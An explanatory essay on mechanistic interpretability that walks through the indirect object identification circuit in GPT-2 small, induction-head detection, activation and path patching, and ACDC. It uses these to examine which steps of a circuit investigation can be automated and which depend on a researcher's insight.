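# Which mechanistic interpretability methods can be automated and which need researcher insight

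## What mechanistic interpretability studies and the steps of an investigation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs by examining the network's internal parts. Developers choose a network's architecture, its training data and the procedure that adjusts its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers its behaviour depends on. They do not write the computation that training produces, and they usually do not know what it is. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the researcher's job to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

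Researchers can also study a network from outside, by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. Such tests can confirm that a network has a capability, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they cannot verify that it lacks one. They also don't show how the network arrives at an answer, and guessing the method is risky. For example, a small transformer that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood "only in retrospect", according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

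### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns the transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer of the network then adds something to that vector. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. There is one at every token position, and every component of the network reads from it and writes to it by addition. After $L$ layers the stream at a given position holds

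$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the two parts of layer $k$, an attention layer and an MLP layer. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Since the total is a sum, a researcher can ask how much one component contributed to it directly, even if many layers lie between that component and the output. The component will usually have indirect effects as well, through later components that read what it wrote.

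An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token position to another. At each position, a head computes a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key at that position and every earlier one. The better the match, the more the head "attends" to that position. The head then collects a third vector, the value, from the positions it attends to and writes the result into the stream at the position where it started. Elhage and colleagues showed that where a head attends is separable from what it copies, so researchers can study each on its own. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the information already at each position, without moving any between positions. MLP layers often seem to be where a model retrieves facts.

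A component's activation is the vector it outputs on a particular input. The network converts the final vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it is a convenient measure of how strongly the model favors one token over the other.

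*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that neural networks are built out of features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. The paper describes units in the vision network InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle, and others that respond to dogs' heads in any pose. But single neurons do not always correspond to single features. One neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reviews the leading hypothesis about why this happens, which is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Researchers try to separate the overlapping features with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn a large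 dictionary of features from activations.

The second term is the circuit, a set of components and connections that together carry out a particular behaviour. Olah and colleagues used the term for features joined by weights, such as wheel and window detectors that feed into a car detector. Research on language models has often described circuits in terms of whole attention heads and MLP layers, which are coarser units than features.

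### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known circuit of this coarser kind is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes unfinished sentences. After reading "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for instance, it should predict "Mary". John is the subject and Mary the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple way to solve it is to list the names, remove any that appears twice, and give the one that is left. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to making "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

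The published circuit contains 26 heads in seven groups, and its main path passes through three of those groups. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that this token has occurred before, and where. At the last word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy the signal into the stream at "to", where it alters the queries of three name-mover heads. A name-mover head attends to names earlier in the sentence and copies whichever name it attends to into the output. The altered query makes it attend less to "John", so it mostly copies "Mary".

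The circuit has four other groups of heads. Two previous-token heads and four induction heads detect the repeated name by a second route. An induction head, a type already known from earlier work, finds the previous occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that came after it. Two negative name-mover heads push the output away from the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging may help the model avoid very large errors. Eight backup name-mover heads normally don't copy the name, but they do if someone disables the regular name movers.

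### Five steps, and who did them

Sharkey and colleagues describe the search for a circuit as a five-step pipeline, slightly simplified here. A researcher chooses a behaviour and test inputs, chooses the units to study, finds which units matter (localisation), works out what they compute and how they combine (explanation), and checks that account against the network (verification). The IOI work went through all five steps, and people made decisions at each.

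The team first chose a behaviour to study. They picked IOI because it occurs in real language and because they could already see an algorithm that would solve it. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them from lists of names, places and objects, using only single-token words so that positions would line up. They also needed contrasting inputs, so they filled the same templates with three unrelated names. In these sentences, Mary and John go to the store and Susan gives someone a drink, which keeps the grammar but removes the repeated name. To disable a head, the team replaced its activation with an average over many of these sentences. An average over IOI sentences would still have carried the information that some name occurs twice, since that is true of all of them, and heads that detect repetition might have appeared not to matter.

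The team used attention heads as units, treating each head separately at each token position. Heads are the only components that move information between positions, which this task requires, so the team left the MLP layers to run as usual. This kept the problem manageable, but the MLP layers evidently do something for the task that the circuit does not describe. Disabling any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them lowered the average logit difference to −1.1, so the model now favoured the wrong name on average. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that the units can also be single neurons, or a head's queries, keys and values taken separately, and that researchers have generally chosen according to how detailed an explanation they want.

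For localisation, the team worked backwards from the output. They used a variety of activation patching, in which one replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run and measures how the output changes. They tested every head in the model for its direct effect on the logits at the last position. Three heads clearly helped the right answer and two clearly hurt it. After checking that the three helpful heads, the name movers, copy names, the researchers reasoned that they next had to explain how those heads select a name, and that this probably depended on their queries. So they searched for heads that affect those queries, and found the S-inhibition heads. Similar reasoning led them from the S-inhibition heads' values back to the duplicate-token and induction heads. The individual measurements were routine, but a person had to read each batch of results and judge what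 to measure next. The team found the backup heads only because someone thought of disabling all three name movers at once, to see whether the search had missed any, and the logit difference dropped by only 5%.

The team worked on explaining the heads alongside this. The name movers were fairly straightforward to explain. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on the right name, which suggested that they copy what they attend to. To test this, the team took the residual stream at a name's position, just after the first MLP layer, and computed what each head would write if it attended only to that name. For the name movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

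The S-inhibition heads took more imagination. The researchers conjectured that these heads pass on two distinct signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first stood. An ordinary IOI sentence always contains both. They therefore built altered sentences in which one signal was intact while the other was reversed or random, and patched the heads' outputs from those sentences into normal runs. The resulting logit difference came out close to

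$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it is reversed, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name. Position counts for more than twice as much as identity. Once the conjecture was on the table, checking it took a table of six numbers. But no patching score contains the thought that a head might pass on a location in place of a name, and nothing in the search procedure would have produced the altered sentences. Sharkey and colleagues call this step "less formulaic" than the ones before it: researchers follow their intuition to a hypothesis, design an experiment for that hypothesis in particular, and often go round several times before they are satisfied. Published papers tend to report only where they ended up.

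Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit against three criteria. The first was faithfulness, or how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behavior. When they disabled every head outside the circuit, the logit difference stayed at 87% of its normal value. The second was minimality, which requires every head in the circuit to make a difference under some condition. All 26 heads met this criterion, though some only barely. The circuit did worst on the third, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to keep behaving alike when the same heads are removed from both. Removing random sets of heads revealed no problem, but a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit's logit difference and the model's, nearly as large as the original logit difference.

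The team also used the explanation to predict that, if the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. This is decent evidence for the duplicate-detection part of the explanation, although the team concedes that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

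GPT-2 small occasionally picks the wrong name, and an account of its mechanism should cover those cases too. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that the 26-head circuit agrees with the model on nearly all the sentences the model gets right but reproduces only about 15% of its errors, a gap hidden by the circuit's good average score. When the researchers restored selected heads that the circuit leaves out, the share of errors reproduced on fresh sentences rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, with almost no loss on the correct answers.

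This work covered one narrow task in a model that was already small by the standards of 2022. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, observe that such analyses have typically taken a great deal of time and more than one researcher, and there are many other behaviours and far larger models to study. Within months of the IOI paper, Conmy and colleagues had written a program for the localisation step, but people still had to choose the task and units and interpret what the program found. Three years later, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, still described the explaining as largely manual. The remaining question is which of the five steps a program can do and which have needed a researcher's insight.

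## What makes a method systematic or dependent on ingenuity

Around the start of 2023, Neel Nanda published a long list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, in which he placed the field's techniques on four spectrums. One runs from scalable techniques, which a program can run on any model to get a simple output, to labour-intensive ones, such as inspecting individual neurons and their weights. The others run from general to specific, from exploratory to confirmatory, and from rigorous to suggestive. Nanda noted in July 2024 that the list was fairly out of date because it left out sparse autoencoders, but the spectrums apply equally well to newer methods.

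You can't infer much about a technique's other three properties, such as generality, from how easily it scales. A general technique works for many circuits, including ones nobody has identified yet. Direct logit attribution, which measures how much each component adds directly to the correct token's logit, is general and easy to automate. The standard detector for induction heads also runs unattended on any model, but it is specific because it finds only induction heads.

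Exploratory techniques help a researcher form a hypothesis, and confirmatory techniques test it. A program can do exploratory work such as plotting the attention pattern of every head in a model, but someone still has to interpret the plots. Confirmatory work can also require ingenuity. Wang and colleagues put thought and manual work into writing altered sentences to test their conjecture about the S-inhibition heads, and the resulting measurements could have refuted it.

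Nanda's example of rigorous evidence is activation patching. If patching a single activation is enough to switch the model's answer, that activation very probably carries the information that distinguishes one input from the other. His example of suggestive evidence is reading the texts on which a neuron is most active. Collecting such texts is easy to automate, and Nanda built a website that shows them for the neurons of several language models. But a fully automatic method can still mislead. A neuron's top examples can make it look simpler than it is, because it may respond more weakly to other things that those examples don't show.

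### A definition and three questions

In logic, "systematic" is a technical term that means the same as "effective" and "mechanical". *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives four conditions for a systematic method: it consists of a finite number of exact instructions; it produces the desired result in a finite number of steps if followed without error; a person could, at least in principle, carry it out with only paper and pencil; and it takes "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity". The standard example is the truth-table test, which checks whether a logical formula is always true by trying every combination of truth values for its parts.

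The last condition is vague. In 1936 Alan Turing proposed an exact replacement for the informal definition, under which a method is systematic if a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can carry it out. Every computer program meets that standard, including a language model, whose next token a patient person could work out on paper. The distinction is still useful here because the second condition ties a method to a desired result. Running a language model is a systematic way to produce text but not to produce a true explanation of a circuit, since doing the arithmetic correctly doesn't guarantee that the explanation is true.

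An interpretability method is systematic if, once its inputs are fixed, someone can follow its steps without further judgement and get the result the method is meant to deliver. A method depends on ingenuity if its success requires someone to propose a good idea that no step of the procedure supplies. Most investigations involve some of each, so it helps to ask what a person must supply before a method runs, whether it needs judgement while it runs, and whether its output needs interpretation afterwards.

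Before running ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), the search program by Conmy and colleagues, a person has to choose a behaviour, prompts that elicit it, contrasting prompts, the units into which to divide the network, a way to score the output, and a threshold below which an effect counts as negligible. The program then tests connections one at a time and removes the negligible ones without human intervention. It returns a diagram of the remaining connections, but someone still has to work out what each part does.

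How a researcher sets up an automated method can determine how well it works. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on two tiny transformers known to implement particular algorithms. It did poorly when it replaced activations with ones from other inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) claims that circuit discovery generally cannot find a circuit for an algorithm that nobody specified in advance. This seems too strong for localisation, since ACDC takes no algorithm as input, and Conmy and colleagues used it to find that some unexpected token positions help GPT-2 small choose correctly gendered pronouns. The claim is closer to the truth for explanation, because someone has to think of an algorithm before anyone can check whether the located parts carry it out.

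### A detector that began as a discovery

The induction-head detector is a hard case for these definitions. It is now fully automatic, but someone first had to discover induction heads.

Induction heads continue repeated patterns. Suppose a model has read "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr" again. An earlier head has already copied each token's identity to the next position, so the position of "Dursley" records that "Mr" came just before. The induction head's query at the second "Mr" matches that record, so the head attends to "Dursley" and raises that token's logit.

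Elhage and colleagues found such heads in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers. They first computed, for pairs of heads, how strongly the later head's weights read from what the earlier head writes. The scores showed a group of second-layer heads whose keys depended on one first-layer head, which mostly attended to the previous token. (According to a later correction, a software bug introduced an error into the published chart of these scores, but the heads still passed the next test.) The researchers then ran the model on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* and found that these second-layer heads often attended to an earlier copy of the token that was about to come next.

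That suggested a rule, which the team tested on a string of random tokens repeated three times. The test was demanding because the model got no help from knowing which words usually follow which, yet the heads still attended to the right places. Computing the scores was routine, but the researchers had no procedure for finding the rule in the attention patterns or for coming up with random tokens as a good way to test it.

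The test then became the detector. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined an induction head by two properties that it shows on repeated random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one, which they call prefix matching, and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to, which they call copying. They had an older test based on the head's weights, but analysing weights is much more complicated in large models with MLP layers, so they defined the heads by behaviour. To measure prefix matching, one feeds the model $n$ random tokens followed by the same $n$ tokens again, and computes

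$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{n+i,\;i+1}$$

where $A_{q,k}$ is the share of attention that the head gives to position $k$ when it is at position $q$. Position $n+i$ holds the same token as position $i$, so $i+1$ is the place just after the earlier copy. A score near 1 means that the head almost always attends there. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) uses the same measure, with 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, and counts any head that scores above 0.3 as an induction head.

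Once a person has supplied a model and a cut-off, the detector runs without human judgement. Nanda used the same code to chart the induction heads of 40 models. The output still needs some interpretation, because the score measures what a head does on random tokens, and the head may do other things in ordinary text. When Wang and colleagues ran these tests on GPT-2 small, two of the induction heads in their circuit were among the five highest scorers for prefix matching. But most of the name-mover heads, including the negative and backup ones, also affected the next token's logit on the random sequences, so copying alone would not have distinguished them from the induction heads, which have a different role in the circuit.

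So the detector is systematic, although it rests on a discovery that took ingenuity. Researchers can apply the procedure to another model without having the original idea again, but they need a new idea for each new kind of head. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes heads that copy whole words made of several tokens. When Meta's model Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", ordinary induction heads attend to "window", while these heads attend to "ane". A score for attention to the next token is unsuited to finding them, so the researchers designed one for attention to a word's last token.

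### Searches that no computer can finish

Exhaustive search needs hardly any ingenuity but is usually impossible to complete. To find the smallest circuit for a behaviour, one could test every subset of a network's connections and keep the smallest that preserves the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues divided GPT-2 small into units with about 32,000 connections between them, which gives $2^{32{,}000}$ subsets, a number with more than 9,600 digits. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the search is known to be intractable and that researchers have therefore developed many approximations.

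The exhaustive version is still systematic, even though it is impractical to run. The same is true of the truth-table test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes becomes unworkable in practice once a formula has more than a few variables. Whether a method needs ingenuity is separate from whether it is practical to run. ACDC's steps are just as mechanical, but it is practical because the reduced network it produces need not be the smallest. In one case, the order in which the program tested connections changed the result.

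Even an exhaustive search can leave many competing explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched exhaustively through a tiny network that computes XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, each with hundreds of possible interpretations. Someone who stopped at the first circuit would have had very little reason to believe that this was how the network worked, despite its perfect score. One can also start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network, but there is no systematic method for choosing the candidates.

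### Three kinds of automation

ACDC and the induction-head detector are fixed algorithms whose designers specified every step. Researchers also automate with trained models, such as a language model that reads the texts on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. The model learned to do this without anyone writing rules for it, so it can supply some of the interpretation that ACDC leaves to people. Its descriptions can be fluent but wrong. Barez and colleagues warn that a single explainer can repeat the same error across every feature it analyses, whereas human investigators are at least somewhat independent of one another.

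Interpretability agents are language models that choose which experiments to run. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a growing body of work in which these agents propose, test and revise hypotheses. It adds that explanations from automated methods can be brittle, and that verifying them still takes a lot of resources.

An agent can automate a method that depends on ingenuity, but this doesn't make the method systematic. If an agent rather than a person had conjectured that the S-inhibition heads pass on a position as well as a name, the investigation would still have depended on the agent having that idea, and the same agent might miss it on a second run. Once people have checked the code of a fixed algorithm, they know what it will do on the next network, but an agent's success on one circuit is only evidence about how it will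 do on another, so its explanations need checking case by case.

| Method | What a person supplies first | Judgement while it runs | Work left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction-head detector | A model and a cut-off | None | Finding out what else the heads do |
| Exhaustive circuit search | Behaviour, prompts, units and score | None | Choosing among circuits and explaining them |
| ACDC | The same, plus a threshold | None | Explaining the parts |
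| Trained explainer | Features and example texts | The explainer's, learned in training | Checking the descriptions |
| Interpretability agent | A question and tools for experiments | The agent's | Checking the explanation |
| Analysis by hand | A question | The researcher's | Checking the explanation |

Barez and colleagues recommend that people do the work in the second and last columns even when a machine does the rest. In their proposed workflow, people define the scope and decide what counts as a valid explanation, and the automated system applies those criteria at scale. People then audit some of its explanations, investigate failures and decide what the findings mean.

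### Nanda's warning against automating too early

Nanda called automation a vital goal and thought it the most realistic route to understanding superhuman systems, but he worried that people would attempt it too soon. He wrote that newcomers commonly dismiss labour-intensive methods and jump to whatever obviously scales. If they haven't first understood some circuits properly, they can easily fool themselves with techniques that don't work. By his count, the field had about three well-understood circuits in real language models, and he thought it plausible that researchers should not focus too hard on automation until they had at least 20 diverse ones. Researchers would then refine a technique until it worked on the known circuits, use it to search for new ones, and study those closely to check whether it still worked.

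Analysis by hand may never reach the models people most want to understand. Conmy and colleagues called manual inspection a major obstacle to studying larger models, more behaviours, and behaviours that combine many smaller circuits. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this problem the "interpretability labor bottleneck" and argues that finding circuits by hand in GPT-2 was a breakthrough, but frontier models have far too many features for people to work through. Twenty circuits from models the size of GPT-2 small might also be a poor guide to how a model a thousand times larger works.

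Still, evaluating automated methods has relied on circuits that people had already found by hand. Conmy and colleagues judged ACDC largely by whether it recovered such circuits. This test penalizes a program for including a component that the human analysts missed, and the published IOI circuit does leave out heads that matter.

Induction heads are the best evidence that analyzing small models by hand can help explain large ones. Olsson and colleagues tracked how these heads formed during the training of 34 transformers, using a definition that came from analyzing a two-layer model. They wanted to know whether the heads account for most in-context learning, which is the improvement in a model's predictions later in a text. They showed this in small models without MLP layers by disabling heads. They also found induction heads in the large models, but had only correlational evidence that the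 heads play this role there.

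## Activation patching and path decomposition

Activation patching is the field's standard tool for localisation. It measures how much each component matters for a behaviour, and researchers can use it without first knowing what the component does. The induction-head detector, by contrast, can only find a kind of head that someone has already described.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs of the model. For IOI, the clean run could use "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and a program saves every head's activation. The corrupted run uses a similar sentence with a different answer, such as one where Mary gives the drink and the next word should be "John". The patched run uses the corrupted sentence again, but the program replaces one head's activation with the one saved from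 the clean run. If this makes the model more likely to predict "Mary", that head carries some of the information that distinguishes the two sentences.

The usual score compares the three logit differences (the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John"):

$$s = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run. The score is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75, so patching this one head restores three quarters of the logit difference lost to the corruption. A score of 0 means the patch didn't change the logit difference. A negative score means it shifted the model further toward the wrong answer.

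GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing all of them takes 144 patched runs for each pair of sentences. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts, which comes to 72,000 patched runs. A program can run this whole loop without human judgement. The same loop works for MLP layers, single neurons or the whole residual stream at one position. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with large units, such as the residual stream, before moving to smaller ones. For large models, gradient-based approximations can make the sweep much faster.

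Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, which is called noising. They put corrupted activations into a clean run and look for the patches that break the behaviour. The first version is called denoising, and it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it, and the two methods often give different results.

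### Splitting the output into routes

When a program patches a head, the change can affect every later component, so a high score doesn't show whether the head wrote "Mary" into the output directly or influenced another head that did. Researchers tell these apart by splitting the model's computation into the routes that information can take through it.

The simplest decomposition is direct logit attribution. A token's logit is the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector $w$ that belongs to that token. The stream is a sum of component outputs, so the logit difference is a sum as well:

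$$LD = (w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}) \cdot \Big( h_0 + \sum_{k} (a_k + m_k) \Big)$$

Each attention output $a_k$ is the sum of its heads' outputs. One ordinary run is therefore enough to compute what every head and MLP layer adds directly to the logit difference, without patching. Layer normalisation rescales the stream before the logits are computed, so the sum is exact only if one treats the scale as fixed. The method also doesn't measure a component's indirect effects. The S-inhibition heads matter a great deal for IOI, mostly because they change where the name movers attend, and their direct contributions don't include this effect.

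Elhage and colleagues extended the idea to whole routes from input to output, in what they call path expansion. A transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers computes

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes \left( W_U W_{OV}^h W_E \right)$$

Here $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, $W_U$ turns vectors into logits, $W_{OV}^h$ determines what head $h$ copies, and $A^h$ is the head's attention pattern. The factor to the left of each $\otimes$ moves information between positions, and the factor to the right acts on the vector at each position. The first term is the route that skips every head, so it can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other terms is a route through one head, and a researcher can study it separately.

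This sum is exact only in a model without MLP layers, and only if one takes the attention patterns as given. An MLP layer is nonlinear, so its output for a sum of inputs is not the sum of its outputs for each. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, get around this by giving every route its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running sum. The input $x$ reaches the output by four routes, so they label its four occurrences separately:

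$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

If all four copies are the same, the result is the original network. To test the path through both layers, one changes $x_3$ and leaves the other three unchanged.

The number of routes through a model makes testing all of them impractical. Ignoring the MLP layers, GPT-2 small has $13^{12}$, or about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$, routes, because at each of its 12 layers a route can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them all. A program that tested a thousand routes a second would need more than 700 years to finish. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, left experiments on whole routes out of their study, noting that the number of routes grows exponentially with depth. So a person, or a rule that a person has written, must choose which routes to test.

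### Testing one route at a time

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find the IOI circuit. It measures how much a sender head affects a receiver, which can be the query, key or value of a later head, or the final logits. It takes four runs:

1. The model reads a counterfactual sentence with three unrelated names, and the program saves all activations.
2. The model reads the ordinary IOI sentence, and the program saves all activations again.
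3. The model reads the IOI sentence once more. The sender gets its counterfactual activation, and the program holds every other head at its ordinary value. The program records what the receiver's input would now be.
4. The model reads the IOI sentence a last time with only that receiver input changed. Everything after it runs normally, and the program measures the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in the third run stops the sender from influencing the receiver through them. This lets researchers distinguish cases that look the same in ordinary patching. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, one head either affects the output only through a second head, or affects it directly while the second head merely amplifies the signal. Patching just the direct connection from the first head to the output changes the result in the second case but not the first.

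Each round of this is also a loop over all possible senders. In the IOI work, people decided between rounds which receiver to examine next. A program could make that decision too, because testing connections takes much less compute than testing whole routes. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. With three inputs per receiver, that makes about 28,500 connections, and a program can test all of them and keep the ones with large effects. ACDC automates the search in roughly this way.

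Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised path patching to test claims about any set of routes. The researcher lists the routes that supposedly matter, and the program feeds a different input to all the others. If the claim is right, the output should stay the same. They tested the standard account of induction heads in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers. The account scored only 28.2%, on a scale where 0% is no better than treating the two induction heads as irrelevant and 100% is a perfect match on every example.

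The team then improved it in stages, each of which began with someone noticing a pattern, while a program computed the scores. They saw in the attention patterns that several first-layer heads attend substantially to the current token, so the induction heads might read that token through them as well as directly. Adding those routes, and dropping some that seemed unnecessary, brought the score to 48.6%. Another first-layer head attended to several recent tokens, which suggested that the model matches phrases longer than one token, and adding routes for this raised the score to 55.2%. After highlighting the words on which the account still failed, they noticed that one of the two heads also favours tokens merely because they appeared earlier in the text. Allowing for this brought the score to 73.5%.

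Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this way of generating hypotheses "labor intensive", and also tried a crude automatic alternative. They patched each head of GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. They then built a circuit by adding heads in order of importance. Two of the 144 heads recovered 72.8% of the model's performance, and eight recovered 98.0%. This is a strong result for such a simple rule, at least on one narrow task, but the rule only lists heads and doesn't explain how they produce the number. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares models trained in different languages, calls path patching the field's most widely accepted technique and adds that on its own it only identifies important heads.

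### Choices that change the answer

Before patching, a person has to choose the counterfactual prompts, the metric, the units and the token positions. There is good evidence that these choices affect which components seem to matter. Patching a given list of heads or routes is then systematic and needs no judgement while it runs. The work that remains afterwards is mainly explaining the heads it identifies.

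Patching can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with IOI examples, which the table adapts to a clean sentence of the form "Mary and John … John", where the answer is "Mary".

| Counterfactual sentence | What is different | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is "John", now the second name | The answer's identity and position |
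| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is "John", still the first name | The answer's identity, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Susan | No name appears twice | Whether a name is repeated at all |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | All the names | All the relevant components |

Someone who used only the second row could not discover that the S-inhibition heads pass on a position. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest broad changes when confirming a circuit and small changes when exploring, because small changes narrow down what each component tracks.

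Zhang and Nanda tested such choices by repeating the search for the IOI heads with different settings. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they changed only the second "John", they detected at most one of the three name movers, the heads that write the answer. When they changed the first mention of each name, almost every version of the method detected all three.

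Results also depend on how the input is corrupted. Some researchers have added random noise to a word's vector instead of swapping the word for another. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the MLP layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was hardly visible with swapped words. On IOI, noise also made a head that detects repeated names look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms by giving it inputs unlike anything it saw in training. They recommend swapping words where possible.

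Still, adding noise can reveal components that swapping in activations from a carefully chosen input misses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that seem to help the model recognise that a number comes before the hyphen. The model normally continues with another number 88.1% of the time. Corrupting the heads' input with noise lowered this to 82.5% for one and 83.9% for the other, but giving them the activations for a different number hardly changed it. Whether those heads belong in the circuit depends on whether the behaviour being explained includes recognising a number.

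The choice of metric can hide a component for arithmetical reasons. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted model gave the right name a probability of only 0.03, so a head that suppresses that name could lower its probability by at most 0.03, barely enough to count as a detection. They missed one of the two negative name movers when they measured probability but found both with the logit difference. Probability also exaggerates effects near a threshold. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

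Both papers prefer the logit difference, but a patch that simply damages the model will look like an improvement on this metric. The corrupted model gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one, and damage will shrink that gap. With the invented numbers above, a patch that gave "Mary" and "John" equal logits would score 0.5 without restoring any information about the right name. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately and computing several metrics, which adds little work once the runs are done.

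Similar choices affect how good a finished circuit appears. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define how to test a circuit, and the seven published studies they compared all used different combinations. Wang and colleagues got their faithfulness figure of 87% by disabling whole heads, although they had described the circuit in terms of connections. When Miller and colleagues instead cut connections, at the token positions Wang and colleagues had specified, the median score was well above 100%, meaning the circuit favored the correct answer more strongly than the full model did. Scores were also much higher when they calculated a percentage for each sentence and then averaged than when they averaged first and then calculated the percentage.

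More than one of these numbers can be right, because the result depends on what replaces the original activation. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny hand-built transformer that calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing this connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection is irrelevant by that test, but setting it to zero removes the position information and breaks the model. This difference explains ACDC's uneven results on the tiny transformers in the earlier experiment. Conmy and colleagues had taken the circuit for zeros as the correct answer even when the program replaced activations with those from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the correct circuit for each replacement method, ACDC and two other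 search programs recovered it perfectly.

The choice of replacement values partly defines the question. Miller and colleagues suggest using zeros if researchers want the IOI circuit to include whatever the model uses to predict that the next word is a name. If researchers take that prediction as given and want to know how the model picks between the names, averages over similar sentences are better. A program can run every combination of settings on a list and report which components appear under all of them, which would make the results less dependent on any one setting. Someone still has to write the list and decide which question to ask when the results differ.

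### Backup heads

A sweep can also mislead even when all its settings are sensible. One reason is that some components take over when others are disabled, as the backup heads in the IOI circuit do. Disabling all three name movers causes only a 5% drop, so they appear to hardly matter, though they normally do most of the copying.

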